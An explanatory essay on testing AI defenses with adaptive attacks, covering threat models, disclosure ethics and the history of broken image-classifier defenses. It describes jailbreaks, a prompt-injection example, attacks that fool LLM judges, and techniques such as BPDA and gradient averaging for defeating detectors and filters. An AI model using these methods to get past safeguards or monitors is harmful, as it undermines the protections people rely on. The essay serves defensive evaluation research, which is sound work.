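# Can AI defenses be trusted when their developers refuse to build adaptive attacks?

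## Adaptive attacks, static tests and the ways a developer can decline to attack

An AI defense is a measure meant to keep an AI system working as its developer intended when someone tries to make it do otherwise. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas and a training method that makes an image classifier harder to fool. Developers usually support a new defense with test results. In a static test, they run a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, or adjusted through feedback, to take account of how that defense works.

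Specialists put far more weight on adaptive attacks than on static tests. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tell developers to evaluate protections against strong adaptive attacks. Yet many developers release defenses without doing so. Some think it wrong to build attacks, others keep their designs secret or lack the money and skill, and some postpone the work. How far anyone else should trust such a defense depends first on what passing a test can show.

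### What a defense claims to withstand

A developer's claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one the claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, gives an example of a well-specified claim, that a classifier is 90% accurate when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that limit is about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Fooling the classifier by repainting half the picture would be informative, but it would not disprove the claim,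 which covers only changes within the limit.

White-box attackers see the model's parameters and the defense's design, as when somebody downloads an openly released model and computes which pixels to change in an image. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and observe outputs, like a customer typing into a company's chatbot. There are levels of access in between, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output from those who see only the finished text. Access is separate from adaptation, since a customer who rewords a request after every refusal is adapting without seeing the model's parameters or the defense's design.

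Most research on attacking language models studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by placing instructions in material the model reads, such as a hidden line on a web page telling an email assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. For both, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targeted tasks, on which the attacker gets the forbidden result.

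### Security as a worst-case claim

To measure ordinary accuracy, a developer can draw a few hundred typical inputs and take the average. That does not work for security, because the attacker picks the input. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness for a classifier $f$ as the worst-case loss. Averaged over $n$ ordinary inputs, it is

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \in B(x_i)} L(f(z), y_i).$$

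Here $x_i$ is a natural input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $L$ measures how wrong the model is. The set $B(x_i)$ holds every altered version of $x_i$ that the threat model allows, such as all images in which no pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount. The formula averages over natural inputs, using the most damaging allowed change to each one. Random testing is a poor way to find that change. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a determined attacker may go straight to one.

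The same point holds for any kind of attack. Let $A$ be all the attacks the threat model allows and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. The true vulnerability is

$$V = \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

A tester tries only a subset $T$ of $A$, and the best success rate within $T$ cannot exceed $V$, so the result is a lower bound on vulnerability. A defense with a 0% attack success rate on a static test could have a true vulnerability anywhere from 0% to 100%. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve language-model defenses, most of whose reported attack success rates were near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

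Adaptive tests also give only lower bounds on an attacker's success rate, since no tester tries everything, but their bounds tend to be higher. It helps to score these tests by target, counting a target as broken if any attack breaks it. If one attack breaks half the targets and another breaks the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use either one can break them all.

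Strong, well-known attacks can score so low against a new defense because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, people tuned them against earlier defenses. The standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks on image classifiers compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most, and then take many small steps in that direction. A defense can scramble this signal without removing any of the images that fool the classifier. The standard attack then fails, and a static test gives the classifier the same score as a robust one. An attacker who understands why the attack failed can recover the direction by querying the model many times, or can optimize a different quantity.

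Adaptive attacks are harder to build and score for language models than for image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that a jailbreak has no natural size limit comparable to a small change in pixels. Text comes in discrete pieces, so gradients are a poor guide, and no formula defines a harmful answer. When they wrote, human experts still found stronger attacks than algorithms did. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and they count a successful attack as a failure if it causes the judge to mislabel the answer as harmless. So a failed attack on a chatbot is weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on an image classifier, and a good adaptive test costs more to run.

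### Why testers assume the attacker knows the design

Defenses should be tested against attackers who know how they work, even if, as a developer might object, real attackers rarely do. The standard argument for this comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

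Any secret can leak, so a designer should keep few of them and make each one easy to replace. A key can be changed quickly, but changing a design that already runs on a million machines is slow, and everyone who relies on it is exposed until the change is complete.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in an AI defense if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker is assumed to know how the system draws them. A fixed set of numbers added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Nasr and colleagues extend the assumption to computing power, so a defense that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours should not count as secure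 just because its developer had a smaller budget.

This is a harsh standard, and a company that mostly faces casual misuse may get a real but temporary benefit from keeping its filter's rules secret. But robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box attacker with the same goals and permitted inputs, and the converse does not hold.

### What persistence and passed tests are worth

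Two small calculations, with invented numbers, show how much these distinctions matter.

Suppose each tailored attempt on a defense succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

If a 2% attack success rate means that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 35 attempts. Such a defense stops only attackers who give up early. But attempts may not be independent. If 2% of forbidden requests always got through and the rest never did, 200 tries at one randomly chosen request would still have only a 2% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, could do better than the calculation for independent attempts suggests.

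The other calculation shows how much passing a test should raise an observer's confidence that a defense is robust. Suppose that 20 of 100 new defenses are robust and pass every test, while the 80 fragile ones pass a static test 90% of the time. Then 72 fragile defenses pass along with the 20 robust ones, so the probability that a passing defense is robust is 20/92, or about 22%, up from 20% before the test. If all 100 instead take an adaptive test that fragile defenses pass only 10% of the time, eight fragile ones pass, and the probability is 20/28, or about 71%.

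| Test passed | Fragile defenses that pass | Chance that a passing defense is robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Static | 90% | about 22% |
| Strong adaptive | 10% | about 71% |
| Weak adaptive | 50% | about 33% |

The last row matters because an attack can be called adaptive even if little effort went into it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defenses against inputs altered to fool a classifier and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with some adaptive evaluation. The original developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. The results also depend on the starting figure. If only 5 defenses in 100 are robust, a defense that passes even the strong adaptive test has about a 34% chance of being robust.

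### Four ways of declining

Developers who publish a defense without a serious attack on it get there by different routes, and it is easy to run these together.

One way a developer can decline to attack is to refuse on principle. The defense-only norm holds that researchers should build protections and should not build, or should not publish, attacks. Several recent papers on jailbreak defenses use language close to this. *Snare* (2026), which describes a defense that steers an attacker's automated search toward safe or traceable results, says in its ethics statement that the work relies only on public attack methods and provides no new tools that would make misuse easier. *DoubtProbe* (2026) presents a defense "rather than a new attack method" and includes attack experiments only to assess robustness. Such statements do not show whether a developer tailored an attack to the defense. Tramèr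 and colleagues broke their thirteen defenses using only techniques already well known in the literature, so a developer can tailor a published attack to a new defense, which a strict defense-only norm would forbid, and still truthfully say that the work introduces no new attack method.

A developer can also withhold the code that others would need to test a defense. The makers of Glaze, a tool meant to protect artists' work from imitation by AI, keep its code closed. This makes outside testing slow or impossible, though the developer may still test the tool privately. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing both the source code and the trained model, partly because a short conference paper rarely specifies a defense completely. They report that the researchers who analyzed a batch of 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than evaluating their security.

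A developer can instead leave the attacks to outsiders, which is often reasonable. In third-party red teaming, people outside the organization that built a system try to break it. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace red teaming to American military simulations in the 1960s. They compare running a benchmark to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Outsiders have no attachment to the defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that a developer who has spent months on a defense can easily assume that it works, and must then switch entirely to trying to prove it useless. The drawback of relying on outsiders is that some of them must choose to test the system and have enough access, time and skill to do it, preferably before people start relying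 on the product.

A developer can omit adaptive attacks without having a policy against them. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present RobustJudge, a framework for testing language models that grade other models' answers. The attacker plants text in a submitted answer to win a better grade. Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks and 8 existing defenses. They also built a new grading prompt, choosing its components by how well they held up against one attack. That attack made Mistral-7B fail to prefer the better answer 96.25% of the time with a widely used prompt and 14.17% of the time with the new one. They then checked the new prompt against two other attacks, one of which still made the same model fail 38.33% of the time. All three attacks were fixed templates that nobody rewrote to target the new prompt, and the paper's limitations section leaves "defense-aware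 adaptive attacks" to future work.

Li and colleagues attacked a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud with a search guided by the scores it returned, but they did not attack their own prompt in the same way. In the one case they examined on the service, adding long stretches of irrelevant text to the optimized answer could substantially raise its grade. They shared their findings with the company.

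A fragile defense passes a static test just as easily whether its developer skipped adaptive attacks on principle or for lack of time. But the reason affects how the missing test could be supplied. If the developer merely omitted it, a few more weeks of work might be enough. If the code is closed, attackers need access to it, and if the developer refuses on principle, someone else must be willing to attack the defense.

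### Building, describing and releasing an attack

Attack research involves at least three acts: building an attack, describing it to others, and releasing the code or data that lets them run it. A researcher can take each step without taking the next, but arguments about whether attack research is ethical often treat all three as one act.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defense they had broken, offered to share code or examples so that the developers could check the results, and then published their methods and the code for all their attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a February 2026 paper, presents a new class of attack that works against the safeguards of deployed AI systems, but leaves out details that an attacker would need. To check whether this made a difference, its authors watched experienced research engineers try to implement the algorithm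 from the public paper, and concluded that doing so took substantial further research and development.

A developer can also release attack data without building a new attack. *Membrane* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents based on a memory of earlier jailbreaks. It introduces no new attack technique, but it publishes the jailbreak data used to prepare that memory. The paper acknowledges the dual-use risk that research intended for protection can also be used for harm, and weighs it against the fact that outsiders cannot reproduce or audit a defense without seeing its training data.

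A developer who fears helping criminals could still build an adaptive attack, use it in private and publish only the success rate. Readers would then have to take the developer's word for how hard anyone had tried to break the defense, which is a serious drawback given how the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined fared. But the developer would have a far better idea of whether to deploy the defense than if they had refused to build the attack at all.

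Three arrangements are meant to give some people the evidence without giving it to everyone. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected developer about a weakness first and publish after an agreed time or a fix. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, for example, was published at least six weeks after the AI companies whose systems it tested were told. In staged disclosure, researchers release a finding in steps, to more people or in more detail as the danger falls. Managed access makes data, code or a model available only to vetted people under stated conditions. An independent tester could then examine a closed defense without its code becoming public.

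## The ethical case for doing only defensive research

The main argument for a defense-only norm is that a published attack may help people who could never have devised it, and its victims may have no way to protect themselves. Supporters can also argue that researchers share responsibility for misuse they could foresee, and that attack work draws talent and prestige away from protection. But most of these arguments are about publishing an attack, so they have much less force against a developer who builds one in private to test their own defense.

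### Who gains from a published attack

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious actors could easily build their own version and that defenders needed the model to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these arguments hold for AI. Their framework compares how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

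What attackers gain from a publication depends on two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from one another. AI agents that write attack algorithms, like those in the Claudini project, make this more likely. The second is their ability to absorb and apply what they read, which matters most when the publication leaves much of the work undone. Both factors also affect what defenders gain. What defenders can then do depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how difficult and costly it is to spread.

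Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to have made it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this range to people with little skill, while a new idea mainly helps experts who had narrowly missed it. Attackers can also act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of security research on language technology, cites the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers struck within a day of disclosure for more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities.

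Papers on attacks can help attackers, which is a good reason to be careful about what goes into a paper. It is a weaker reason to do only defensive work, because defensive papers can help attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability. Someone who knows how a detector works, for instance, may be able to avoid it. Their example is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news so they could study the threat. The researchers ran Grover's articles through their own detector and kept the ones that got past. Those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Yet Lent and colleagues found that some developers of defenses thought their own methods were unlikely or even impossible to misuse.

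### When nobody can fix the weakness

Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so disclosing a flaw publicly after warning the company tends to favor defenders. Many other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. AI misuse often exploits habits that are even harder to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't count the wider benefits of open science.

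Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, accepts part of this argument. In a podcast interview, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he said that a 90-day warning achieves little for inputs that fool image classifiers, because ten years of research had not fixed the problem. He was unsure whether AI should follow the disclosure norms of software security or of biology, where advance warning of a way to make a new pathogen would not protect anyone.

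People may want to know about a danger even when it can't be fixed. Lent and colleagues discuss an imagined medical implant with a security flaw that nobody can repair because the manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to informed consent, but it may destroy their peace of mind and give them nothing in return. Shevlane and Dafoe are skeptical of the phrase "let the users decide for themselves" because it sounds empowering only when users have something useful to decide.

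These examples all involve systems that people already use. If nobody relies on a new defense yet, its developer can hold it back until it works. After release it may be too late, because artists cannot recall pictures that others have copied, and a company cannot recall a model whose parameters strangers have downloaded. A developer who won't be able to patch a weakness after release has more reason to look for it beforehand, and can do so without publishing anything.

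Declining to build adaptive attacks can also hurt people. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini describes someone cautious who keeps their images off the internet. A developer offers them a tool that is supposed to stop AI models from learning from the images, so they upload the images. A year and a half later, the training algorithms have changed, the tool no longer works, and they are worse off than if they had never heard of it. Carlini grants that such a tool cannot hurt someone who was going to upload the images anyway. The harm therefore falls mainly on people who would otherwise have been careful.

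### Responsibility for foreseeable misuse

A researcher who publishes a working attack can often expect that somebody will misuse it. Supporters of the defense-only norm can argue that the researcher then shares the blame, even though a criminal carried out the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the usual excuse that another group would soon have published the same attack. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

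The norm of doing only defensive research would cause problems if everyone followed it. With no one building adaptive attacks, users would have only static tests to rely on, which many fragile defenses pass. Harm from fragile defenses would then be foreseeable too. Developers could not attribute that harm to mere inaction, because releasing a defense with a reassuring score is an action, and it encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Lent and colleagues therefore ask researchers to weigh the harm of abandoning a study as well as the harm of carrying it out.

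Carlini's own defense of attack work is less idealistic. He wrote the essay *Why I Attack* in June 2024 because some people were angry with him for breaking defenses. They said he did not care about humanity and wanted to make them look bad. In *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, he concedes that he did not choose his career to do the most good. He attacks systems because he enjoys it and is better at it than at most other things. He reasons that a person's impact is roughly their skill multiplied by how much the work matters, so people should do what they are good at, provided the work does more good than harm. He could not recall rejecting a vulnerability on ethical grounds, and explained that he tends to look only for attacks that seem beneficial in the first place.

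This leaves the attacker to judge what is beneficial. Lent and colleagues compare much current research on language-model security to "gray hat" hacking, in which people break into systems without permission, mean well, and answer only to their own moral compass. They want the field to behave more like "white hat" hackers, who work with the owners of the systems they test. Their proposals for "white hat NLP" (natural language processing) include:

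- planning to limit harm from the start of a project, and not adding an ethics statement at the end;
- warning affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication, and saying so in the paper;
- releasing code that demonstrates the attack when this is appropriate, and otherwise explaining why not.

They also want more security work on languages other than English, because attackers can use a model's weaker languages to get around its safeguards.

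None of this is an objection to developers attacking their own defenses, since they already have the owner's permission. The proposals mainly affect what developers do next if the attack also works on other people's systems.

### Talent, prestige and double standards

Attack work may also do harm by drawing people away from defensive work. In Taggart Tech's *Shiny, Sharp Objects*, a cybersecurity teacher complains that most learners hope to become penetration testers or red-teamers, whose job is to break into systems, and blames a "cultural obsession with attack".

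Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked for a similar imbalance in the academic literature. Zhang took 16 systematization papers, which organize what is known about a fairly mature area, and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 attack papers for each defense paper.

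The balance between attack and defense papers cited in the 16 reviews depends heavily on the publication venue. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, while several leading AI conferences had more defenses than attacks. Computer vision conferences had far more attacks than defenses.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| Security venues | 2.10 |
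| AI venues | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS (AI conference) | 0.82 |
| ICML (AI conference) | 0.84 |
| ICLR (AI conference) | 0.95 |
| AAAI (AI conference) | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |

The overall ratio is sensitive to the choice of reviews. Before removing duplicates, Zhang's counts for the 16 reviews add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses, and without it the ratio falls to 1.10. If we instead leave out a review of methods for proving that a model is robust, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, the ratio rises to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews may not reflect everything the field produces.

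The labels "attack" and "defense" also matter. Zhang classes tools that protect people from facial recognition as attacks, because they work by defeating a recognition system. Each paper also counts only under its main contribution, so a developer who builds a demanding adaptive attack to evaluate a new defense still adds to the defense total.

Zhang finds that attack research began to outpace defense research around 2016 and that the gap widened as the field grew. Zhang accepts that some areas are heavy on attacks because they are young, and researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them. But because the gap kept widening, Zhang thinks a likelier cause is that an attack paper has to show only one failure, whereas readers expect a defense to hold up across many models and attackers. Zhang wants more reward for defense research but does not call for fewer attack papers,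 and leaves open what the new incentives should be. So even if the imbalance is real, it is an argument for funding and publishing more defenses, which developers can test with attacks.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) is less tolerant of attack papers that only slightly improve an existing jailbreak. The post draws on the history of buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. After the original article on exploiting them, researchers did not write hundreds of papers on minor variations. The contributions that mattered were new ways of exploiting the flaw and new defenses against it. But the version on ICLR Blogposts makes an exception for attacks that expose a vulnerability in a model or defense "that is claimed to be robust", which includes adaptive attacks on new defenses.

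Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that reviewers are easier on attacks than on defenses. Attack papers can assume too much about what an attacker can see and do, while defenses have to be almost perfect. They examine a 2023 paper on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests for records so that the software will not flag the one they are after. The paper assumes the attacker has white-box access to the software, which Eykholt and colleagues would expect only the hospital's IT staff to have.

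The attacker also needs to know who else has been opening records. With the complete access log, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the extra requests 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, these figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Eykholt and colleagues argue that anyone who could get all this information would probably have easier ways around the software. They want researchers to judge the whole system, including monitoring that could spot an attacker probing the model.

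This is fair criticism of papers that present a laboratory result as a realistic crime, but the remedy is to test against a more realistic attacker, who has to get past the passwords and monitoring around the model. If a developer relies on monitoring to notice an attacker's practice runs, somebody has to find out whether an attacker who knows about the monitoring can avoid it. When a company has released its model's parameters, every attacker has white-box access.

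### When an attack is dangerous even in private

An attack that stays on the developer's own computer helps nobody in the Goldilocks zone and exposes no one who is waiting for a patch. It brings no public prestige, although it uses working hours that could have gone into the defense. If making a weapon is wrong whatever happens to it, then a locksmith is also wrong to try picking a lock before selling it. The remaining worries are that the attack will leak or that making it is itself hazardous.

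A simple model shows when this worry should win. Let $q$ be the probability that a defense is fragile and $d$ the probability that an adaptive test reveals this. Let $L$ be the harm if people rely on a fragile defense, $p$ the probability that the attack escapes, and $H$ the harm if it does. Suppose that the developer will hold back any defense that fails. Ignoring the cost of the work, building the attack does more good than harm when

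$$q\,d\,L > p\,H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{H}{L} < \frac{q\,d}{p}.$$

In the previous section's invented example, 80% of new defenses were fragile and a strong adaptive test caught 90% of those, so $q\,d = 0.72$. If the attack used in the test has a 1% chance of escaping, the developer should build it unless an escape would do more than 72 times as much harm as reliance on a fragile defense.

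For most defenses, an escaped attack would do much less harm than that. An attack tailored to an unreleased filter has no target if the developer drops the filter. A universal jailbreak that also works on other companies' models is more dangerous and more tempting to steal. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the attack on isolated machines during the test and saving only the results afterward. The teacher at Taggart Tech recommends isolating dangerous tests both logically and physically, and accepts that this makes them harder to observe.

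Attacks that can spread by themselves need more caution, because they can get out of control even when their creator means no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, a computer program that a graduate student expected to spread harmlessly but that proved far more virulent.

The case against building attacks, even in private, is strongest in biology. Careless handling in a laboratory can start an outbreak, and knowing how to make a virus may help defenders little, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Testing AI safeguards can raise a related problem, because a tester who wants to confirm that a jailbreak extracts instructions for a biological weapon would have to produce those instructions. The tester can often avoid this by having the safeguard block a harmless topic and attacking that instead, though success there might not carry over to the dangerous topic. Where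 no good substitute exists, a developer without secure facilities has a sound reason to refuse to run the test and to leave it to someone who has them.

### Few developers refuse in print

Few published papers contain an explicit refusal to build adaptive attacks. Ethics statements more often resemble those of *Snare* and *DoubtProbe*, which do not rule out tailoring an existing attack to the new defense. The Glaze team keeps its code closed to hinder people who want to strip the tool's protection, but that decision concerns what the team releases rather than whether it builds attacks.

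Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them, and none of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure. Some developers of defenses described their work as free of risk, or even as morally noble. Lent and colleagues do not report anyone refusing to build an adaptive attack, but they were not looking for refusals, so this is only weak evidence that there were none. A developer who objects to attacks may also leave them out of the paper without saying why.

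Weak testing is much better documented than ethical refusals to build attacks. *Are adversarial example defenses improving* noted that people had at least begun trying to attack their own defenses, but still did so incorrectly in almost all cases. In *Yet another broken defense*, Carlini describes a defense accepted at a top conference. When he told its developers about a bug, they changed the defense. He found a bug in the new version, and they said they had another fix but could not give him the details he needed to evaluate it. Without those details he could not test the fix, whatever the developers thought about the ethics of attacks.

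## Image-classifier defenses, 2017 to 2024

Research on image classifiers provides the longest record of outsiders attacking defenses that their developers believed in. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025, later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. In the early years, most developers tested only against known attacks. By 2020, most were also trying to break their own defenses, but outsiders still broke them.

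### How an attacker alters an image

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. A classifier may label an altered image of a cat as guacamole, even though a person still sees a cat. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a classifier that outperforms people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing under attack.

Researchers test most defenses on small pictures. The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, but with three color values per pixel it still consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker with white-box access starts from a natural image $x_0$ with correct label $y$ and repeats one step:

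$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is again the error of the classifier $f$. The attacker moves each of the 3,072 numbers a small distance $\alpha$ up or down, using the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to choose the direction that increases the error. $\mathrm{Proj}$ then pulls back any number that is further from its original value than the threat model allows. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat an undefended classifier.

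### Ten detectors

Since nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label altered images correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject those images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. The developers of seven detectors did not release their code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those detectors before attacking them.

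They began with an attacker who does not know that a detector is present. Six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger known attack. They then tailored an attack to each detector by adding a penalty for being caught. In its simplest form, the attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c\,\big(\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + \ell_{\text{detect}}(x')\big).$$

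The first term keeps the change small, $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and $\ell_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector does not flag the input. The number $c$ sets the balance between them.

One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial MNIST images when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who targeted it succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more than without the detector. Another detector checked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels. It worked on MNIST because the edges of those images are almost always pure black, and standard attacks happened to leave faint gray marks there. An attacker could evade it by leaving the edges alone, and the pattern did not exist on CIFAR-10.

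The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They found that their formula guided PGD-style optimization poorly, and rewrote it to fool many randomly reduced copies of the classifier at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, although people still could not see them, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. A developer who stopped after the first tailored attack could have reported an adaptive test and still greatly overestimated the detector's resistance.

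### Obfuscated gradients

Rounding is a simple way for a defense to cause gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.53, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker can still raise the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

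In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Rounding and similar operations can remove the gradient or make it wrong. Random changes to each input make the gradient different each time it is computed, and very long chains of computation can make it extremely small or extremely large.

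Athalye and his coauthors found ways around all of these. If a defense first processes the image with some function $g$ that leaves it nearly unchanged, an attacker can apply $g$ when computing the classifier's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker acts as if the pixel's unrounded value affects the classifier, finds that the value should go up, and keeps raising it until it crosses the next rounding threshold. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still lead to an adversarial example. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

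If the defense applies a random transformation $t$, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

One defense randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". A later attack averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

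Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided singling out weak defenses by examining every paper at ICLR 2018, a leading AI conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, all within the threat models that the developers had chosen. The partial break was of Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. Overall, 78% of the defenses failed at least partly, though nine papers from one conference are a small sample.

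The study also lists cheap warning signs. Something is probably wrong with a test if:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed;
- an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.

A developer who objects to designing new attacks could still run these checks, since they only require comparing the results of existing attacks. But the checks miss some fragile defenses.

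### Defenses whose developers had attacked them

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. In an essay published alongside their study, Carlini counted only three defenses without such a test among the thirteen they studied.

All thirteen defenses came from leading AI conferences, but Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the study cannot show what share of all defenses were fragile. They reported the results for every defense they selected. The developers of twelve confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

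Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defense to survive because it looked so well tested. It combined an ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each kind of object. If the classifier labeled an image "truck", the truck detector checked whether the image looked like a truck. The developers had designed an attack that first fooled the classifier and then tried to pass the detectors for all the wrong labels. But once the classifier answers "truck", an attacker needs to pass only the truck detector, and trying to pass the others uses up the limited change allowed to each pixel. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time and attacked only its detector, which lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

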